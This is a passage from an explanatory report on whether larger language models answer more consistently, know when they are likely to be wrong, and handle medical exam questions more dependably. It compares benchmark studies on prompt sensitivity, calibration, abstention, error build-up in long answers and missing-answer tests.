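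Individual models still differed widely. On a test that asked models to classify short texts as positive or negative, the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-4 mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, varied by 8 points between prompts. The accuracy of Mistral 7B, which has nearly twice as many parameters, varied by 50 points. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model the figure was 92 points, so it must have scored no more than about 8% on one prompt, when guessing would get about half the answers right. This model reasons before it answers, and the test allowed only 32 tokens, so it may often have reached the limit before answering. Further scoring problems could therefore explain some of the differences between models.

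Larger models may even be less consistent on some tasks. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score a sequence of actions against a written instruction. Within the Qwen 3-VL and Gemma 3 families, larger models tended to be more sensitive to the instruction's wording. Scoring actions is different from answering questions, but this result is a reason to be careful about assuming that larger models are more consistent at every task.

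Training can change how steady a model is without changing its size. Zhou and colleagues found that tuned GPT models were steadier across phrasings than raw ones. On IFEval++, Llama 3.3 70B scored 71.0% on reliable@10, while its predecessor Llama 3.1 70B scored 57.1%. But newer versions aren't always steadier. On MMLU, Llama 3 8B and the later Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same average success rate across wordings, but the older model was 10 points ahead when a model had to succeed on all five wordings.

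Dong and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on prompts similar to those in IFEval++, and its reliable@10 score rose from about 35% to over 45%. Training on a general set of instructions lowered the score slightly. The prompts that raised the score were different variants of the same original prompts used in the test, so the improvement may not carry over to other tasks.

Reasoning has mixed effects. Turning it on raised the reliable share for all six Qwen 3 models on GSM8K but lowered it for all six on MMLU. On MMLU, Qwen 3 32B lost 7.1 points of accuracy and 23.2 points of reliable share. When the models scored actions, reasoning made GPT-5.1 more robust to rewording and Claude Sonnet 4.6 less robust.

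A buyer choosing between two sizes of the same model can therefore reasonably expect more consistent answers from the larger one, if the task resembles these benchmarks. Parameter count is a poor guide for comparing different families or different versions of the same size, so the buyer would need to test both models on several wordings of the actual task.

A small model may be enough when software can check its answers. On IFEval++, Qwen 3 4B beat Llama 3.3 70B when the smaller model had three attempts at each prompt, with a program to pick out a correct reply, and the larger model had only one. This approach is practical for requirements such as word counts and commas, but Dong and colleagues warn that it may be difficult in fields without such a program.

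## Do larger models know when they are likely to be wrong?

When no program can check a model's answers, the model's confidence could help people decide which ones to check by hand, if it is lower on the wrong answers. Before tuning, larger models tend to be better calibrated than smaller ones, meaning their confidence matches their accuracy more closely. After tuning, size is a weaker guide. Some large models attempt almost every question, including those they get wrong, while some small ones often decline to answer.

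### Where the confidence figure comes from

Researchers can read a model's confidence from its token probabilities. If a model has to choose from options A to D and gives the letter B a probability of 70%, its confidence in B is 70%. This works less well for free text, because the model may split its probability between wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington". It also works only if the developer makes the probabilities available.

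A chatbot can state its confidence as a percentage when asked, but it generates that percentage like any other text, so the figure may not match the token probabilities.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly gives another estimate of its confidence. If it gives the same answer eight times out of ten, its estimated confidence in that answer is 80%. A refinement called semantic entropy groups answers that mean the same thing and measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. This approach can't detect errors that the model makes consistently.

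### Calibration error and discrimination

Here is an invented example in which three models answer the same five questions. All three get the same questions right and wrong, but their confidence differs:

| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 (right) | 90% | 60% | 100% |
| Question 2 (right) | 90% | 60% | 100% |
| Question 3 (wrong) | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Question 4 (right) | 60% | 60% | 100% |
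| Question 5 (wrong) | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| **Calibration error** | 18 points | 0 points | 36 points |
| **Discrimination** | 0.58 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence, weighted by group size. Model X gave three answers at 90% confidence and got two right (67%). It gave two at 60% confidence and got one right (50%). The gaps are 23 and 10 points, so the error is 3/5 × 23 + 2/5 × 10 = 18 points.

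Discrimination here is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model Y, though perfectly calibrated, does no better than chance. Model Z has the worst calibration error, yet a user who checked every answer below 100% would catch both mistakes. (Real studies need far more than five answers, since one answer can change these figures a lot.)

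### Larger base models were better calibrated

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that question-answering models of the time, such as Google's T5, were often accurate but poorly calibrated. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues tested four Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. All four were trained on the same amount of text, so the comparison nearly isolates the effect of size. On the multiple-choice questions in BIG Bench, a large and varied collection of tests, calibration error was lower for larger models and when the prompt included solved examples.

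The largest models were well calibrated only when the prompt listed the options with letters. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration significantly worse, and models also struggle to reject every option in medical tests. Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the BIG Bench tasks.

They also had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. Larger models did better on most measures of this self-assessment. In another experiment, they trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would get it right. The models predicted well on the kinds of question used in training. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of question, but the predictions on those were poorly calibrated.

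*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models tend to be calibrated at this stage. If a model's probabilities were systematically too high or too low, rescaling them would reduce the loss, so training tends to correct them.

### What tuning changed

Tuning can undo this calibration without changing a model's size. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, reproduced by Kalai and colleagues, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning (training that rewards preferred answers) and less so afterward. Human ratings are one likely reason. Developers often base the rewards on them, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

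The calibration lost through tuning may be partly recoverable. Kadavath and colleagues' tuned models also looked miscalibrated, but adjusting the temperature setting made them fairly well calibrated on several tests. Raising the temperature moves a model's probabilities closer together without changing their order, so this result suggests that tuning had exaggerated the models' confidence without erasing the information behind it.

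Larger models may still be better calibrated after tuning. According to a secondhand summary of *SimpleQA*, OpenAI's test of short factual questions, GPT-4o was better calibrated than GPT-4o mini, and o1-preview was better calibrated than o1-mini. All four were overconfident. OpenAI has not disclosed the models' parameter counts, so these comparisons are only indirect evidence about size.

### Stated confidence on medical questions

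*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,965 multiple-choice questions from five medical specialties. The researchers started with 655 questions from licensing exams and had GPT-4 reword each one twice. Each model chose an answer and rated its confidence in each of the four options, with the ratings adding up to 100%.

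Less accurate models tended to be more confident. Across models and specialties, accuracy had a correlation of −0.40 with average confidence in correct answers. These are the results for GPT-4o and the five models that best show the effect of size:

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 63.0% | 64.4% | 59.0% |
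| Llama 3 70B | 63.4% | 57.3% | 59.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama OpenBio 70B | 59.2% | 77.9% | 77.7% | 78.1% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 57.8% | 57.7% | 58.6% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.4% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 46.0% | 75.5% | 74.4% | 76.4% |

Omar and colleagues found no consistent relationship between model size and the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers. But in both pairs of models from the same family, the larger model did better. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B overstated their accuracy by about 30 points, while Qwen 2 72B's average confidence almost matched its accuracy and Llama 3 70B was slightly underconfident. The larger model in each pair was also slightly more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, while the reverse was true of the smaller model.

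Size doesn't guarantee that a model knows when it is likely to be wrong. Llama OpenBio, a Llama model tuned for medicine, has as many parameters as Llama 3 70B, but its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 19 points and was the same for right and wrong answers.

None of the 12 models' confidence scores would have helped much in deciding which answers to check. The largest gap in confidence between right and wrong answers was 5.9 points, for Llama 3 70B (the study's text gives GPT-4o's 5.4 as the largest, which contradicts its table). Llama 3 70B's confidence had a standard deviation of about 23 points among both right and wrong answers, so many wrong answers had higher confidence than many right ones. This is especially worrying in fields such as radiology, where acting on a confident error can harm a patient.

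The study tested models from 2024 or earlier and used a single prompt. It tested only stated confidence percentages, so the same models' token probabilities might have distinguished right from wrong answers better.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

If a test gives one point for a correct answer and no penalty for a wrong one, a guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, so guessing always scores higher than declining to answer.

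Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions. It is certain to get 60 right and has a 20% chance on each of the other 40. If it guesses on those 40, its expected score is 68%, with 32 wrong answers. If it declines to answer whenever it is unsure, it scores 60% with no wrong answers. Guessing would therefore score eight points higher on a leaderboard based on accuracy.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs k points, then:

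expected score for answering = p − k(1 − p)

This is above zero only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the test should set the penalty at t/(1 − t), which is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in each question's instructions. Without it, a model cannot adjust its caution to the penalty, and no single model will do best at every penalty unless it is always right.

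An earlier version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but possibly less than it would give a reasonable answer with invented details. The paper's calculation shows what accuracy scores reward, but not how much of the guessing in current models comes from developers pursuing those scores.

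OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. o4-mini was slightly more accurate but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

Adding parameters can't remove all the wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a calibrated model that has learned only to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds for models of any size, because birthdays follow no pattern from which a model could infer a missing one. Tuning the model to decline would avoid these errors. OpenAI argues that declining can even be easier for a small model, because one that has learned no Māori can decline a question in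 Māori, while one that has learned a little has to estimate whether it has learned enough to answer.

### A factual test that counts abstentions

The company Artificial Analysis built a test that scores wrong answers and abstentions differently. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Models answer without web search or other tools, and the instructions tell them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model marks each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The test then produces three figures:

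- **Accuracy** is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- **Hallucination rate** is the share of the remaining questions that it answers incorrectly, instead of declining or giving a partly correct answer.
- **Omniscience Index** is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so it runs from −100 to 100.

The hallucination rate is close to the share of failures that Zhou and colleagues measured, and it has the same weakness: it doesn't reflect how many failures there were. The table therefore adds the share of all questions that each model got wrong, worked out from the published figures:

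| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | about 49% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 49% | 81% | about −10 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy of the 36 models. GPT-5 got more than twice as many questions right as Claude 4.5 Haiku, but scored lower on the index because it answered so many others incorrectly.

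Among models with published parameter counts, accuracy clearly rose with size, but hallucination rates didn't consistently fall. Jackson and colleagues conclude that parameter count alone can't predict a model's score on the index. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, for example, scored higher than some models of similar or larger size. General benchmark scores didn't reliably predict index scores either. Llama 3.1 405B did well on the index despite trailing newer models on most other tests, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did well on general tests but poorly on this one.

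The index also has flaws. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth. OpenAI's GPT-5 helped write and select the questions, which could favour the company's models. The questions are meant to be hard for leading models, so the rates don't describe ordinary use.

These are launch results from November 2025, and newer models answer more questions correctly. The blog Live in the Future reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 57% on accuracy, a record when it came out in April 2026, with a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten. If those figures are right, it got about 38% of all the questions wrong, compared with 49% for GPT-5. Its hallucination rate was still higher than GPT-5's because the rate covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, and GPT-5.5 had fewer of those.

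Developers can train a model to abstain. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to favour correct answers over "I don't know", and "I don't know" over wrong answers. Compared with training that rewarded only correct answers, this cut wrong answers on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, from 79.1% to 8.9%, and reduced correct answers by only 3.1 percentage points. The more cautious model must have declined at least 73% of the problems, so it would be of little use to someone who needed most of them solved. Simpler ways of rewarding abstention sometimes produced a model that declined everything.

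### Errors that build up in long answers

In a long answer, a model bases each new sentence partly on what it has already written, including any mistakes. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) argues that larger models start with fewer errors but get worse faster as the answer goes on. Chakrabarti tested 11 models from the Qwen 3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3 families on three sets of topics. A version of Claude with web search split most of the answers into claims and checked whether it could find support for each one.

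The table shows the Qwen 3 results on LongFact++, the set with the most topics. The last column is the factor by which the odds of an unsupported claim (the ratio of unsupported to supported claims) grow between the start and end of an answer, calculated from his fitted model:

| Parameters | Supported claims overall | Unsupported claims at the start | Relative rise by the end | Growth in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
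| 0.6 billion | 37.1% | 63.0% | 13.9% | 1.5 times |
| 1.7 billion | 51.7% | 38.3% | 48.5% | 2.1 times |
| 4 billion | 59.3% | 26.5% | 86.6% | 2.7 times |
| 8 billion | 65.0% | 21.2% | 96.6% | 2.7 times |
| 14 billion | 68.7% | 18.7% | 82.1% | 2.2 times |
| 32 billion | 75.2% | 11.1% | 152.8% | 3.1 times |

The paper's claim that bigger models are less reliable is based on the relative rise in unsupported claims, which can look large when a model starts with few errors. The largest model's unsupported claims rise from 11% to roughly 28%, while the smallest model's rise from 63% to roughly 72%, so the largest is still far more accurate at the end. The growth in odds is less sensitive to the starting point, and it doesn't increase steadily with model size above 4 billion parameters.

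Chakrabarti also asks whether the model's own uncertainty gives any warning of these errors. He compares the model with a stronger one, which he calls an oracle. For each possible next token, he takes the logarithm of the model's probability divided by the oracle's:

δ = log(model's probability / oracle's probability)

He then averages δ² over the possible tokens, weighting each by the model's own probability. This average splits exactly into two parts:

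average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

He calls the average of δ the bias and its variance the risk. Suppose a model gives two drug names 50% each, while the oracle gives them 80% and 20%. The values of δ are then −0.47 and 0.92. The bias is 0.22, which is only 0.05 when squared, while the risk is 0.48. If the oracle had also given each name 50%, the bias and the risk would both be zero, but the model's uncertainty would be the same, so we can't infer the risk from the model's uncertainty.

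Risk made up 31% of the total of risk and bias for the Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and 49% for the one with 14 billion, because bias shrank faster than risk as the models grew. Within an answer, the model's uncertainty jumped at the first unsupported claim, then lost half of that increase in less than one token. The spread of δ took three to five tokens to lose half of its increase. Semantic entropy was about 30% lower on the unsupported claims that directly followed the first one than on the first one itself. A warning system based on the model's own uncertainty could therefore miss many later errors.

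One unsupported claim also made another more likely. In answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model followed an unsupported claim with another 50% of the time, compared with 29% after a supported claim. For the smallest model, the figures were 80% and 74%. The larger model made unsupported claims less often in both cases, but they were more clustered.

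To test whether the risk causes later errors, Chakrabarti adjusted the models' probabilities during writing to reduce the variance of δ without changing its average. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by between 35% and 74%. But the adjustment uses probabilities from the oracle, a stronger model, so some of the improvement may come from the oracle's better knowledge. Having to run the oracle alongside the first model also makes the adjustment impractical as a fix.

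The paper is a preprint by a single author, and no humans checked Claude's judgments of the claims. The models had at most 32 billion parameters and ran with reasoning switched off. Bias and risk measure disagreement with the oracle, not with the facts, so they can miss mistakes that the tested model and the oracle share. The pattern after the first unsupported claim was similar when a DeepSeek model was the oracle, so the result is less likely to depend on the choice of oracle.

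## Do larger models answer medical questions more dependably?

Within a model family, larger models usually answer more medical exam questions correctly, and their answers more often stay correct when a question's format changes. It is less clear whether they are more likely to reject all the options when none is correct. Medical training can raise a small model's exam scores to the level of much larger general models, but it hasn't reliably made answers more consistent. Studies sometimes seem to contradict each other, largely because they pose questions and grade answers differently.

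### Exam scores with the options shown

Nananukul and Kejriwal found that larger models led smaller ones by 8.7 points on average, but the lead varied a lot between tests. It was 13.4 points on MedBullets, a set of 303 patient cases written for exam practice; 10.8 on MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams; 8.8 on MedQA; and only 1.3 on PubMedQA. All six larger models beat the human expert score of 87% on MedQA, but only two of the six smaller ones did.

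OpenAI and Alibaba haven't disclosed the size of the larger models in their pairs. When the researchers substituted open-weight models of known size, the average lead fell from 8.7 points to 7.2. One substitute, Qwen 3.5 35B, answered with reasoning off, while the smaller model in its pair, Qwen 3.5 9B, had it on. The larger Qwen led by 1.4 points in that comparison and by 4.3 when both had reasoning off. Six pairs is also a small sample for a statistical test. After a strict correction for the number of tests in the study, the original 8.7-point lead narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance.

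Google's MedGemma 27B got 84.7% of all 3,076 questions right, slightly ahead of Llama 4 Maverick (83.9%) and Mistral Large 3 (83.7%), which have 400 billion and 675 billion total parameters. The margins are small enough to be chance, but even a tie is impressive for a model with 27 billion. MedGemma is larger than Llama 4 Maverick by active parameters, though, because it uses all 27 billion for each token and Maverick uses only 17 billion.

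Combining the six smaller models didn't make up for their size. When they voted on each question, they got 85.1% right, while the best of them, DeepSeek V4 Flash, got 86.8% alone.

### Taking the options away

Nananukul and Kejriwal asked twelve of the models the same questions without the answer options, because doctors don't get a short list of diagnoses that is certain to include the right one. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each written answer matched the key. The test left out PubMedQA, where the answer is always yes, no or maybe. Average accuracy on the remaining 2,576 questions fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them.

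| Model | Total parameters | With options | Without options | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | undisclosed | 89.8% | 65.9% | 24 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 84.9% | 57.1% | 28 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 84.5% | 53.4% | 31 |
| MedGemma 27B | 27 billion | 86.1% | 48.5% | 38 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 9 billion | 83.3% | 46.5% | 37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 62.8% | 30.1% | 33 |
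| MedGemma 4B | 4 billion | 78.8% | 38.8% | 40 |

The two medical models' scores fell the most, and MedGemma 27B dropped from just above the two large general models to well below them. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes a model rely more on the answer options. Their MedBullets results fit that explanation less well, because MedGemma 4B's score fell by 28 points on that benchmark, which was about average.

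The larger model's average lead grew from 10.1 points with the options to 13.4 without them, and it grew in all six pairs. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that multiple-choice tests make small models look closer to large ones than they are. But they point out that the lead doesn't grow if we compare odds instead of percentage points. Going by the average scores, a larger model's odds of being right were about 2.0 times a smaller one's with the options and 1.7 times without them. Two models that both score close to 100% can't be many points apart, so some of the growth is due to the test being easier with the options.

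The falls probably also overstate how much the models depended on the options. Nananukul and Kejriwal describe the two settings as otherwise identical, but their cost records show that every model used fewer tokens per question without the options, and most used less than half as many. MedGemma 27B went from about 1,600 tokens to 180, and Qwen 3.5 9B from about 5,700 to 530. These totals include the prompt, so they don't show exactly how much each model wrote, but 180 tokens minus the question leaves little room for reasoning. The models with the largest falls may have done worse partly because they reasoned less.

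Some questions also make little sense without the answer options. One from MedMCQA asks for "the true statement" about a particular baby tooth. A dentist could write dozens of true statements about that tooth, but only one would match the answer key.

### Seven versions of each question

Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, got a different result when they removed the options. They tested 11 models on about 3,150 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical parts of MMLU, and asked each question in seven ways:

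- as the original multiple-choice question
- with the right answer always in position D
- with no letters beside the options
- with Roman numerals instead of letters
- with an instruction to pick the three wrong options
- with "None of the provided options" in place of the right answer
- as an open question with no options

They then calculated two scores. ReAcc is the share of questions that a model gets right in all seven versions, so it is a form of reliable@k. ReCon is the share for which the model gives the same answer in all seven, right or wrong.

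The table gives averages for the three sources of questions. An asterisk marks a medical version of the general model in the row above.

| Model | Average accuracy | Right in all seven (ReAcc) | Same answer in all seven (ReCon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 84.4% | 58.0% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 45.6% | 50.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 81.7% | 54.1% | 61.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76.0% | 43.4% | 49.1% |
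| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 35.8% | 39.8% |
| Phi-3.5 mini (3.8B) | 57.1% | 14.8% | 20.0% |
| MediPhi 3.8B* | 54.9% | 11.6% | 15.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.1% | 8.9% | 17.3% |
| Llama3-Med42 8B* | 58.0% | 12.9% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.6% | 6.3% | 9.2% |
| MedGemma 4B* | 52.1% | 3.3% | 6.2% |

Cocchieri and colleagues conclude that reliability rises with size but not with medical specialisation. The best evidence about size comes from the two GPT-OSS models, which belong to the same family and both reason before answering. The larger one scored 5.7 points higher on average accuracy and 10.7 points higher on ReAcc. The wider contrast between large and small models is harder to interpret because four of the five large models were reasoning models and none of the small ones were. GPT-OSS 20B also beat Llama 3.3 70B on both measures with less than a third of the parameters.

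Average accuracy poorly reflected differences in consistency between some of the large models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B had the same average accuracy, but the share of questions answered correctly in every version was 8.5 percentage points higher for GPT-OSS. A buyer who needs the same advice however a doctor enters the question would have good reason to prefer GPT-OSS, but could not tell this from average accuracy alone.

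The results on medical training are mixed. Two of the three medical models had lower ReAcc and ReCon than the general models they came from, but Llama3-Med42 beat its general counterpart on both. MedGemma 4B was more accurate than Gemma but less reliable, with average accuracy 3.5 points higher and ReAcc about half as high. Three pairs of small models, each with its own training method, aren't enough to show whether medical training helps in general.

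ReAcc is a demanding measure, partly because some of the seven versions are harder than others. Finding three wrong options takes an extra step, and rejecting a whole list is a different task from choosing the best item on it. MedGemma 4B got only 5.9% of the questions right when "None of the provided options" replaced the right answer, so its ReAcc couldn't have been above 5.9%, regardless of its results on the other versions. When models changed their answer in just one version, it was usually the "None of the provided options" version, the one asking for wrong options, or the open question.

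The models tended to fail on the same questions across versions. If GPT-5 mini had an independent 84.4% chance of answering each version correctly, it would have got all seven right on about 30% of the questions, but it did so on 58%. However, Cocchieri and colleagues ran each version only once, so chance rather than format may explain some of the reasoning models' changes of answer.

### Why the open questions gave different results

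Both studies tested MedGemma 4B on open questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that its accuracy fell by 40 points when the answer options were removed. Cocchieri and colleagues found that its accuracy rose from about 65% on the original multiple-choice questions to about 70% on the open ones. The other two small medical models in their main chart also did better on open questions, while the three large models did slightly worse. The first study therefore suggests that multiple-choice tests overstate small models' ability, and the second suggests the opposite.

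The two studies worded their questions differently. Cocchieri and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite each question so that it made sense without options, and dropped those it couldn't rewrite. This removed about a quarter of the MedMCQA questions, including those that asked the model to compare the options. But it removed very few MedQA questions, so the removal can't explain why the models did so much worse on open MedQA questions in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study.

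The marking probably mattered more. Nananukul and Kejriwal's judge checked whether the written answer was the same as the key. Cocchieri and colleagues used one model to match each written answer to the closest option, and a second to give credit for valid answers that matched none. If the key is "bacterial meningitis" and the model writes "meningitis", a judge with only the key could reject the answer as too vague, but a judge picking the closest option from bacterial meningitis, migraine, stroke and brain tumour would accept it.

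Both teams checked their marking, but neither check shows which method is closer to a doctor's judgment. For Nananukul and Kejriwal, a veterinarian reviewed 50 of Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts and agreed with 49. In Cocchieri and colleagues' study, people agreed with the matching on 95.5% of 300 answers, and a medical specialist considered 81% of a sample of the second model's decisions fully correct. They also let non-reasoning models work through each question in writing, while MedGemma apparently wrote very little in Nananukul and Kejriwal's open test. Running both marking methods on the same answers would show how much of the disagreement comes from the marking.

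### Memorised questions

Larger models might do better simply because they can memorise more benchmark questions. To look for signs of memorisation, Nananukul and Kejriwal gave models only the answer options and asked them to write the missing question. For example, given a list of four childhood rashes, a model would have to write a question that tests the same point as the original. The best model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, did this for 26.8% of the questions, and the worst, Llama 3.1 8B, for 9.3%.

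Three results could suggest that memorization raised the exam scores. Models that reconstructed more questions also had higher scores, with a correlation of 0.87. The larger model in a pair reconstructed, on average, 7.2 percentage points more of the questions than the smaller one. Models also scored 88.4% on the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% on the others.

But a good student could often guess the question from the options too. Two AI reviewers examined 120 successful reconstructions and judged that 107 could have come from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge. They found none that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. Easy questions may also be easier to reconstruct, which would explain the difference in scores. Among models given the same question, those that could reconstruct it were no more likely to answer it correctly.

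Larger models reconstructed the questions that only they got right less often than other questions, by an average of 6.5 points. If memory explained their advantage, they should have reconstructed those questions more often. In another test, the models were given the first half of each of 180 questions and asked for the rest. Fewer than 1% of the completions were close to the original wording, and naming the benchmark made almost no difference. These results are evidence against word-for-word memorisation as the main source of the scores, though they can't rule out that a model learned something from seeing a question or a discussion of it.

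Models can find the right answer from the options alone, without having memorised it. When Cocchieri and colleagues removed the question and kept the options, the three most reliable models they tested typically picked the right option 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The models may have used clues in the options, such as one being worded more carefully or the other three resembling each other. Without the question, they rarely got an item right in every version, so they were probably relying on clues that disappeared when the format changed.

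### Checking the answer key

All twelve models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's main comparison missed the same 107 questions. On 94 of these, at least eight models gave the same answer, which could mean that they shared a mistake or that the answer key was wrong. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 audit the key without seeing the models' answers, then had a second reviewer try to defend the key on every question Claude flagged.

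| Group of questions | Number checked | Faulty or disputable key |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by all twelve models | 107 | 65 |
| Leading four models disagreed | 445 | 60 |
| Answered correctly by all twelve | 60 | 0 |

The reviewers considered only 22 of the 125 flagged answers plainly wrong. Another 3 were out of date, and the remaining questions were ambiguous or had a second answer that was just as good. Removing all 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points. The models' order stayed the same, except that DeepSeek V4 Flash moved slightly ahead of V4 Pro, with which it had been tied. Faulty answer keys therefore can't explain why larger models did better, but they are a good reason to ignore differences of less than a point between the leading models. AI did both reviews and could share the tested models' mistakes, and no doctor has settled the disputed questions.

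### When the right answer is missing

A doctor who gives a model a list of possible diagnoses may have left out the right one. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models could cope when the right answer was missing. The questions came from MedQA, MedMCQA and a set of difficult real cases published by the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA), in which the model must choose what the doctor should do next. The open-weight models answered 1,200 questions from each source, and the two OpenAI models answered 400.

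The researchers first offered the right answer with one wrong option, then added more wrong ones. Larger models were more accurate, and their accuracy usually fell less with each addition. On MedQA, when the number of wrong options rose from one to three, accuracy fell by about 22 points for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and about 11 for Qwen 2.5 72B. Guessing explains part of this difference. A model that guessed every answer would fall from 50% to 25%, so a model that can answer more questions without guessing has less to lose. On the JAMA cases, the two drops were much closer, at 21.7 points for the smaller Qwen and 17.5 for the larger.

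They then replaced the right answer with "None of the above" and counted how often the model chose it. Guo and colleagues define the humility deficit as:

humility deficit = accuracy − abstention rate

The table shows results for the JAMA cases with three wrong options. Accuracy is how often the model picks the right answer when it is listed, and the abstention rate is how often the model picks "None of the above" when the right answer is not listed. A model that guessed at random would score 25% on both.

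| Model | Accuracy | Abstention | Humility deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.4% | 24.0% | 0.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.3% | 42.5% | 9.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.2% | 31.7% | 35.5 points |
| Gemma 3 1B | 30.5% | 7.3% | 23.2 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.7% | 19.5% | 39.2 points |
| Qwen 3 4B | 50.7% | 25.2% | 25.5 points |
| Qwen 3 32B | 60.7% | 34.4% | 26.3 points |
| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 29.8% | 39.4 points |
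| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 50.7% | 27.8 points |

Guo and colleagues conclude that the deficit worsens as models grow. That is true of the Llama and Gemma models in the table, but it doesn't mean that every larger model became less cautious. Llama 3.2 1B has almost no deficit because it did about as well as random guessing among four options in both tests, so its small deficit isn't a sign of humility. Gemma 3 27B rejected the wrong options more than twice as often as Gemma 3 1B, and its deficit is larger only because its accuracy improved even more.

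Other results go against the claim more directly. In the Qwen 3 family, accuracy and abstention rose by similar amounts between 4 and 32 billion parameters, so the deficit hardly changed. GPT-5.2 was more accurate than GPT-4o but also abstained much more often. The paper's discussion describes GPT-5.2 as having the lowest abstention rate, but in the paper's table it had the highest rate on the JAMA cases.

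The best evidence for the researchers' worry comes from Llama. Abstention fell on all three sets of questions when the model grew from 8 to 70 billion parameters, and on MedQA it fell from 78.2% to 41.3%. However, these models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. When Guo and colleagues let them reason first, the two models abstained about equally often on MedQA, and the larger one abstained slightly more often on MedMCQA. The larger model still abstained less on the JAMA cases, 25% of the time compared with 41%.

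We also can't tell whether Llama 3.1 8B's high abstention rate reflects caution. The study never offered "None of the above" alongside the right answer, so a model that always picked it would have a perfect abstention rate. On MedQA, Llama 3.1 8B abstained more often than it chose the right answer, which gives it a negative deficit, but it may just have been biased toward that option.

Cocchieri and colleagues ran a similar test, replacing the right answer with "None of the provided options". Their three leading models got between 55% and 64% of these questions right, while the three small medical models got between 6% and 29%. This gap may not be due to size alone, because the large models came from different families and had all reasoned before answering. In Guo and colleagues' study, reasoning raised average abstention by 8.5 points on MedMCQA, 4.0 on MedQA and 2.4 on the JAMA cases. Large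 models can therefore look considerably more cautious in a study that allows reasoning than in one that requires an immediate answer.

### Admitting uncertainty

Guo and colleagues found a more consistent problem, which is that how often models chose the last option depended on its wording. In the JAMA cases without a right answer, GPT-5.2 chose the last option about 50% of the time when it was "None of the above", but only 25% of the time when it was "I don't know" and 20% when it was "I need assistance". Any of the three would have avoided a wrong answer. Most of the other models also chose "None of the above" more often than the other two, and a larger Qwen 2.5 model was no less sensitive to the wording than a smaller one.

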